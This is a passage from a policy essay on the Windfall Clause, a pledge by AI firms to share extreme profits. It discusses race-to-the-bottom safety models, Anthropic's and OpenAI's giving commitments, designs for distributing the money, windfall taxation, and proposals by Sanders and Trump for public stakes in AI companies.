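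O'Keefe later wrote that the best option was probably for a firm to issue very junior shares when it signs and place them in a trust. These shares would rank behind all the others and so be worth little at first, which would help a court see the gift as reasonable. Because the trust would already own the shares when a windfall came, it would not have to extract a payment from the company. This makes the promise harder to break, but the investors' objection remains, because other shareholders still lose whatever the trust's shares receive.

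At the report's rates, signing looks like a tolerable handicap in raising money. Without the clause, a firm might be worth $100 billion after raising $10 billion, with all of that value coming from a possible windfall like the one in the 2060 example. If it signed, it would have to sell about 11% of itself to raise the same amount, instead of 10%. The disadvantage is real but probably smaller than the differences in how investors rate rival AI companies. It would grow if investors expected profits above 10% of gross world product (GWP), where the firm would owe half of each additional dollar.

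### Whether a pledge would make the race safer

The investor objection assumes that rivals' decisions are fixed. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack asked what happens if every competitor signs. They added the pledge to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 mathematical model of a race to build transformative AI.

Each firm in the model has a capability, which is how fast it can develop the technology, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to the losers depends on their "enmity", which measures how bad they consider a rival's victory compared with disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, losing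 safely is half as bad as disaster and is worth 0.5.

Suppose the leading firm's capability is 0.3 higher than its closest rival's, both firms know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a level at least 0.3 lower, which gives it an expected payoff of *s* − 0.3. If the rival stays behind, it gets 0.5*s*. It prefers to stay behind when *s* is at most 0.6, so the leader chooses 0.6 and accepts a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

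The pledge makes winning less important. If the winner gives part of the prize to causes that both firms value, the rival gains less by overtaking, so the leader can be more careful. Suppose both firms regard a donation as 30% as bad as a disaster. A pledge of about 49% of the prize is then enough for the leader to choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.85 despite the donation, because it no longer risks losing everything.

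Bova and colleagues also considered firms that sign before they know who is ahead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is again 0.5, two firms that have not signed face a 23% chance of disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.58. Pledging the whole prize removes the danger, because winning is then worth no more than losing. Both firms would agree to this if they considered the donations less than about 42% as bad as disaster. Firms have less to lose by signing when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the chance of disaster is 45% and each firm's expected payoff is only 0.33, so all five would sign if they considered the donations less than about 67% as bad as disaster.

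This result depends on some strong assumptions:

- The pledge binds nobody until every competitor has signed. One firm that holds out can therefore block it, and investors have no unbound rival to turn to.
- A disaster hurts all firms equally. A firm that expected to survive its own accident, or to profit from a rival's, would gain less from the pledge.
- No firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster.
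- The winner pays. A firm that has already won safely would do better to keep the money, but the model has no later stage in which it could do so.

Bova and colleagues argued that the pledge is credible because firms rarely want to leave it once they learn who is ahead. Their argument covers only the period before anyone has won. Even in that period, a leader whose lead is at least as large as enmity would be fully safe without the pledge and would lose money by signing.

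The size of the pledge matters even more. Firms that sign early have to promise the entire prize to guarantee safety. The report's formula takes a 9.8% share in the 2060 example. If the two firms promised that share of the prize, and regarded the donations as 30% as bad as disaster, the chance of disaster would fall only from 23% to about 21%. A rate that investors could tolerate would therefore do little to slow a race, because making winning unimportant would require a rate that took away much of what they are paying for.

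### If chief executives control the money

Bova and colleagues assumed that the winner and the losers value the donations equally. Larks disputed this in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023). A founder who still owned 10% of a company would normally control only 10% of its profits. If the pledge took half of the profits and the founder chose where they went, the founder would have 5% to spend personally and another 50% to spend on causes. Larks thought that, for a rich person with political interests, controlling a charitable fund is roughly as good as owning the money. Rival executives would see an opponent gain trillions to spend on politics they might detest, and would race harder to prevent it. The pledge would also reduce their returns as investors, because rich people tend to own shares in their competitors through index funds.

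In the same model, the pledge changes nothing if the winner values the donations like its own money and its rivals dislike the donations as much as they would dislike the winner keeping the money. If the rivals dislike the donations more, the pledge makes the race more dangerous.

The 2020 report would send the money to a trust or similar body outside the developer's control. Larks objected that no firm seemed to have set up such a trust, and that a firm's managers would have a lot of influence over how one was built. He suggested that firms name the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm. His objection doesn't apply to a pledge with an independent distributor and fixed beneficiaries.

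### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers displaced by AI. Anthropic ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, which addresses part of Larks's worry.

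The 5% was subject to a stockholder vote. Canelakes reported that Anthropic's later filing for its share sale showed it had contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund. This suggests that the vote passed. The shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. That is far more than the expected cost of the pledge in the report's example, and Anthropic committed the shares without waiting for a windfall.

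However, the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its shares and money stay under Anthropic's control until it gives them to somebody else. Anthropic chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that when Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive support. A month later, Anthropic had still not announced a timetable for payouts, though it promised more detail on governance and the valuation milestones.

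Anthropic's chief executive would not have complete discretion. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by people with no financial stake in the company, that generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But the trust oversees the company as a whole, and no contract exists that the beneficiaries or a distributor could enforce.

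The undisclosed details of the milestones could greatly affect the fund's size. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold and each 50% step started from the previous one, the company would pass five milestones and the fund could reach 15% of the shares. If each step were half of the original baseline, it would pass 18 and the fund could reach 41%. The board could decline to add anything in either case. Even the initial 5% of shares is a larger percentage than the report's formula would take of Anthropic's profits until those profits reached about 1.3% of GWP.

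Anthropic's seven founders had pledged 80% of their wealth by June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. At the price of the share sale, the pledges were worth $112 billion, about 7.5% of the company and more than the fund. But they are much weaker. In its filing, the company calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes found, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom.

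The OpenAI Foundation has a firmer claim than Anthropic's fund, because it is a separate legal entity and already owns a quarter of OpenAI's shares.

| Commitment | Trigger | Size | Legal force | Recipient | Can the donor withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, as the report sketches it | Annual profits above 0.1% of GWP | 1% to 50% of the profits in each band | Binding contract | A distributor outside the firm | Only if the distributor agrees |
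| Anthropic's fund | None for the first 5%; a 50% rise in value for each further 2% | 5% of shares, plus any the board adds | Shares contributed; additions optional | A company that Anthropic owns | Terms undisclosed |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | None | 80% of their wealth | Not binding | Undecided | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | None for the shares; a more than tenfold rise in the share price for the warrant | About a quarter of shares, plus the warrant | Ownership | The foundation | Not without the foundation |

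Anthropic's share sale also offers a little evidence on whether investors avoid companies that give shares away. Anthropic announced the fund a month before the sale and still raised a record sum, selling its shares at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78. Investors might have paid more without the fund, and a known stake of 5% is easier to accept than a claim on up to half of the largest profits.

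## Who should distribute the money, and whether governments should tax it instead

Because Anthropic's fund is a company and not a nonprofit foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns, as Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) noted. A body that received windfall payments might handle several hundred billion dollars a year. O'Keefe and colleagues left most of its design to later work, but they proposed four tests for it:

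- **Effectiveness:** it should do as much good as possible with each dollar, or at least reduce the harm that AI causes.
- **Accountability:** nobody should be able to divert the money to private or narrowly national ends.
- **Legitimacy:** the pledge is meant to benefit everyone, so everyone should have some say.
- **Acceptability to firms:** companies should find the arrangement attractive enough to sign.

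These tests often conflict. The cheapest ways to help people are mostly in the poorest countries, but people elsewhere may object to a body that sends them nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested guaranteeing every country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. In their 2060 example, the pledge raises $488 billion a year, and the world may have about ten billion people by then. If the distributor divided all the money by population, the poorest 700 million would get only $34 billion and everyone else would get $454 billion. Dividing only a tenth of the money this way might win much of the same support while leaving far more for the poorest.

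Companies may want a say in how the distributor spends the money, although one purpose of the pledge is to limit their influence over that spending. Letting everyone sue the distributor would make it more legitimate, but it could then spend years in court.

### Three possible distributors

The first of the report's three sketches is a grant-making fund run by experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology. They would pay for the projects that the evidence suggested would do most for human welfare. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. The fund could also cap each grant to limit the damage a corrupt manager could do, but caps would make it harder to spend the money well. With a cap of $100 million, the fund would have to approve nearly 4,900 grants a year.

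The people the fund is supposed to help would have no right to object. O'Keefe and colleagues would rely on Manne's idea of an outside party with the right to sue managers who misuse the money. The managers must not be able to replace this party, which would also need its own income. Even then, it could do little about an honest disagreement over what counts as welfare. The report leaves open whether the fund should count the welfare of animals or future generations, a decision that could redirect most of the money.

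The second sketch is a trust with every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. Trustees would decide how much to pay out and how much to invest. Any beneficiary could sue them for breaching their duties, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over a share worth $49 a year, so the trust would probably also need an outside watchdog. The country that hosts the trust might also seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested setting up several trusts in different countries and cutting off any that became corrupt, but did not say who would decide whether a trust was corrupt.

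The Windfall Clause report proposes letting the trust buy the signatory or its assets, to make the trust more attractive to companies. Some of the windfall would then return to shareholders, so the company would have a reason to press the trustees to overpay.

The third sketch, the AI for Good Fund, would apply AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' 2015 targets on poverty, health and the environment. An oversight body would finance specialist teams and close those that did badly. Its board might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. An outside party could again have the right to sue. The fund would have some legitimacy because governments have already agreed to the goals, but the goals run only to 2030. After that, O'Keefe and colleagues would replace them with other widely accepted aims, such as those in human rights treaties.

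This design gives AI companies the most influence. They could sit on the board, and a signatory could provide AI services in place of some of the money it owes if a team asked for them. A company that valued its services at list price could settle a $10 billion debt for much less. The fund might also choose AI projects where something simpler, such as mosquito nets, would do more good.

### Cash, health programmes or public goods

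A universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, would be simple to explain and would leave managers little discretion to abuse. O'Keefe and colleagues nonetheless argued against spending the whole windfall on it, because other programmes seemed to do more good per dollar, people would not use the cash to pay for public goods, and equal payments are poorly targeted at the harm AI causes.

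| Use of $488 billion a year | What it could pay for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cash payments | $49 each for ten billion people | Far too small to replace lost wages |
| Cash for the poorest | About $700 each for 700 million people | Nothing for displaced workers in richer countries |
| Health programmes | Malaria prevention worldwide, with most of the money left over | The cheapest opportunities soon run out |
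| Public goods, such as medical research | Over ten times the budget of the US National Institutes of Health | Benefits are uncertain and may take decades |

Paying ten billion people even $1,000 a year would take $10 trillion, twice the firm's profit, so the pledge can't fund a basic income that anyone could live on. Delivery would also be expensive relative to the payment. If registering and paying each person cost $2 a year, administration would cost $20 billion.

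Targeted cash would make a much larger difference. A payment of $700 a year is about $1.90 a day, which would at least double the income of anyone living on less than that. If the money instead went to compensate 100 million people who had lost their jobs to AI, each could receive about $4,900. But the distributor would have to decide who had lost a job to AI, which is hard when companies shrink by not hiring.

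The evidence that health programmes are more cost-effective than cash grants has weakened since 2020. The report cited the charity evaluator GiveWell, which then rated deworming and malaria prevention as more cost-effective than cash. In 2022, GiveWell dropped deworming from its list of top charities because the evidence for it was less certain. In November 2024, it concluded that the cash programme run by the charity GiveDirectly did three to four times as much good per dollar as it had previously estimated, largely because recipients' spending also raises their neighbours' incomes. GiveWell still judged the malaria programmes it funds to be more cost-effective than cash.

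At the scale of a windfall, the comparison may matter less than how much money each programme can absorb. GiveWell's estimates imply that its top charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so preventing all those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $3 billion, or 0.6% of the $488 billion windfall. The true cost would be higher because the last cases are the hardest to prevent, but the distributor would still soon run out of the cheapest health work to fund. Cash transfers can absorb much more, although very large payments could push up prices where the supply of goods didn't keep up.

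Public goods such as vaccine research need separate funding, because everyone benefits from them whether or not they have paid. O'Keefe and colleagues were enthusiastic about trying "Liberal Radicalism", a scheme that tops up people's contributions and favours projects with many supporters. It adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. A project therefore receives $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The formula lets the public direct the money without a committee of experts, but it also rewards fraud, because one donor could use 100 fake identities to turn $100 into $10,000.

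### The case for taxing windfalls

The pledge might be unnecessary if governments taxed windfall profits and spent the proceeds themselves. An elected government has a better claim to decide who gets the money than a committee or a board of trustees. It can also force companies to pay, with powers that no distributor has. And because a tax doesn't need companies' consent, public-spirited firms would not be at a disadvantage to domestic rivals that would have refused to sign the pledge.

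Taxation would also raise more than the pledge, even without a special tax on windfalls. At the current US federal rate of 21%, the firm in the 2060 example would owe about $1.05 trillion if all its profits were taxable in the United States, or about $960 billion after deducting as much of its windfall payment as it could. Either amount is about twice what the pledge would raise.

But this money would go overwhelmingly to Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. O'Keefe and colleagues saw global reach as a primary advantage of the pledge. Countries without a leading AI company would have to find their own way to tax the windfall, and many couldn't. Rich governments also share little of their revenue with other countries. Foreign aid was around 1% of US federal spending before the cuts of 2025. The same share of $1.05 trillion would be about $10 billion.

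O'Keefe and colleagues also thought a voluntary pledge would be feasible sooner than a global tax. Six years later, neither exists. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which suggests international agreement on company taxes is possible. However, that deal leaves the revenue with national governments.

A better argument for the pledge is that it would bind a company before the company had a windfall it could spend on lobbying against a new tax. But a government could also act early, by taxing profits above a threshold that no company has yet reached. Like the pledge, such a tax would cost companies nothing at first. However, a later legislature could repeal the tax, while a signatory can't cancel its contract without the distributor's agreement.

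### When a tax should replace the pledge

A company that faced both a large windfall tax and the pledge might have to pay twice for the same purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommended letting a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace the pledge, but not a badly planned national one. They couldn't find a way to write that distinction into the contract in advance, so they suggested that a signatory could later petition an independent international body, which would decide whether the tax replaced all or part of the pledge.

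The Windfall Clause report doesn't settle who would appoint the body's members or what would make a tax legitimate enough to replace the pledge. The body's decision could release a company from hundreds of billions of dollars, so both the company and its home government would have strong reasons to influence it. Suppose the United States proposed a new tax of $488 billion on the firm in the example. If the tax replaced the pledge, the firm would pay no more than before, and it might prefer to give the money to the government that regulates it. The government would gain $488 billion, mostly at the expense of foreigners with no vote on the tax or the body's decision.

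A simpler rule would reduce the signatory's payment only by the new tax revenue that a government spent on the pledge's beneficiaries. If the government raised $488 billion and passed $50 billion to an international fund that served them, the signatory would still owe $438 billion under the pledge. The signatory would pay more in total, which might discourage companies from signing, but the body would check accounts instead of judging legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues did not consider this rule.

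### The Windfall Trust and sharing ownership earlier

The Windfall Trust took up the idea of a fund for everyone. It began as a plan at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, and became a separate nonprofit in late 2024. The planned fund would belong to all of humanity and pay the most vulnerable first.

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the organisation's founding researchers, argued for such a fund. She proposed a global dividend that starts with the poorest communities and expands as the money grows. This answers the report's question about whether poorer countries should get more or quicker help, and it suits a fund that receives little at first. Nvidia's hypothetical payment of $215 million would give about 300,000 people $700 each. Shared equally among everyone alive, it would come to less than three cents each.

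Yelizarova considered the original Windfall Clause probably insufficient, because companies can hide or reinvest profits and AI labs may not be the only firms to gain. She suggested three other sources of money:

- **Shares in AI companies** would be harder to evade than a claim on profits, but a fund would have to buy or obtain them early, before anyone knew which companies would win.
- **Charges on companies that replace workers** could be a condition of access to advanced AI. The companies that supply AI would have to impose them together, and customers might switch to open models.
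- **Taxes on AI profits or capital income** could feed an international fund, if governments agreed to share the revenue.

The organisation's work now looks more like advice to governments than preparation for a global payout. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI and promises help with national plans. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator". This work is useful, but it does not fill the need for an organisation to distribute the money.

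Countries could also share more than money. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguished sharing AI's profits from sharing its use, its development and decisions about it. A poor country may gain more from computing power, reliable internet access and training than from a small dividend, because these would let its own people build AI products. Seger and colleagues saw the Windfall Clause as a middle way between philanthropy and state taxation. They argued that the public should settle the trade-offs between kinds of sharing by taking part in decisions about AI. This supports the report's legitimacy test, but it doesn't explain how to organise a vote among billions of people.

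In *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024), Huang and Sam Manning challenged the pledge's whole approach. They argued for spreading ownership and opportunity before AI creates great wealth, rather than redistributing profits afterwards. People who already own part of an AI company don't have to rely on its managers to honour a promise, and people with the skills and tools to use AI can earn some of the gains themselves.

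Skills may not be enough if AI does most work more cheaply than people, but owning capital would still help. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) notes that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs survive, because a larger share of income may go to the owners of capital. But poor people may have to sell what they own. Yelizarova described how Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Many sold them cheaply because they needed cash, and a few buyers became very rich. A scheme for sharing ownership would need rules against early sale, or a fund that held people's shares for them.

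### American proposals for a public stake

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund of this kind. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

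That would cost $350 billion a year, almost three-quarters of the pledge's payment in the 2060 example, and it wouldn't require any company to earn a windfall first. Divided among everyone in the world, the money would come to about $43 each. But AI companies that are spending heavily on growth pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to pay the public. The fund would shrink in any year when the shares rose by less than the payout.

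O'Keefe and colleagues considered a public wealth fund as an alternative to the pledge and found several obstacles. Buying large stakes would be very expensive, and company boards can resist with a "poison pill", which typically dilutes a buyer's stake once it passes 10% to 15%. Taking the shares through a tax avoids both problems, but not the other two they identified: one owner would hold large stakes in competing companies, and courts might treat the transfer as a seizure requiring compensation. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, also warned of a constitutional challenge, according to PYMNTS's *Congress Weighs Public Stake in AI’s Potential Wealth Boom*. If the government had to pay full compensation, the bill would cost about as much as the fund was worth.

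The bill would prevent the dilution that Larks identified as a weakness of the pledge. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reported that companies would have to give the government half of any new shares they issued. A company would therefore have to issue twenty shares to sell ten to investors, which would make raising money much more expensive. Foreign rivals not subject to the tax would not have that cost.

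Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI may still want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. The report similarly argues that people who expect a share of a company's profits will want it to succeed. However, a government that relies on AI shares to pay its citizens may hesitate to restrain the companies that issued them.

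The Sanders bill answers the report's questions about who should pay, in what form, and who should control the money, but only for Americans. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but the bill will expire with the old Congress. Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

Trump has also shown interest in a public stake in AI companies. In June 2026, he planned to discuss with the companies how Americans might receive shares in them, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reported that no legal mechanism existed. Chow (2026), in *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*, reported that in July Trump said companies making "tremendous amounts of money" would make a contribution to the American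 people, but declined to explain what form it would take. The Congressional Research Service found that the administration had published no detailed plan as of July. Trump's remarks leave open how much companies would pay, whether they could refuse and how the money would reach the public.
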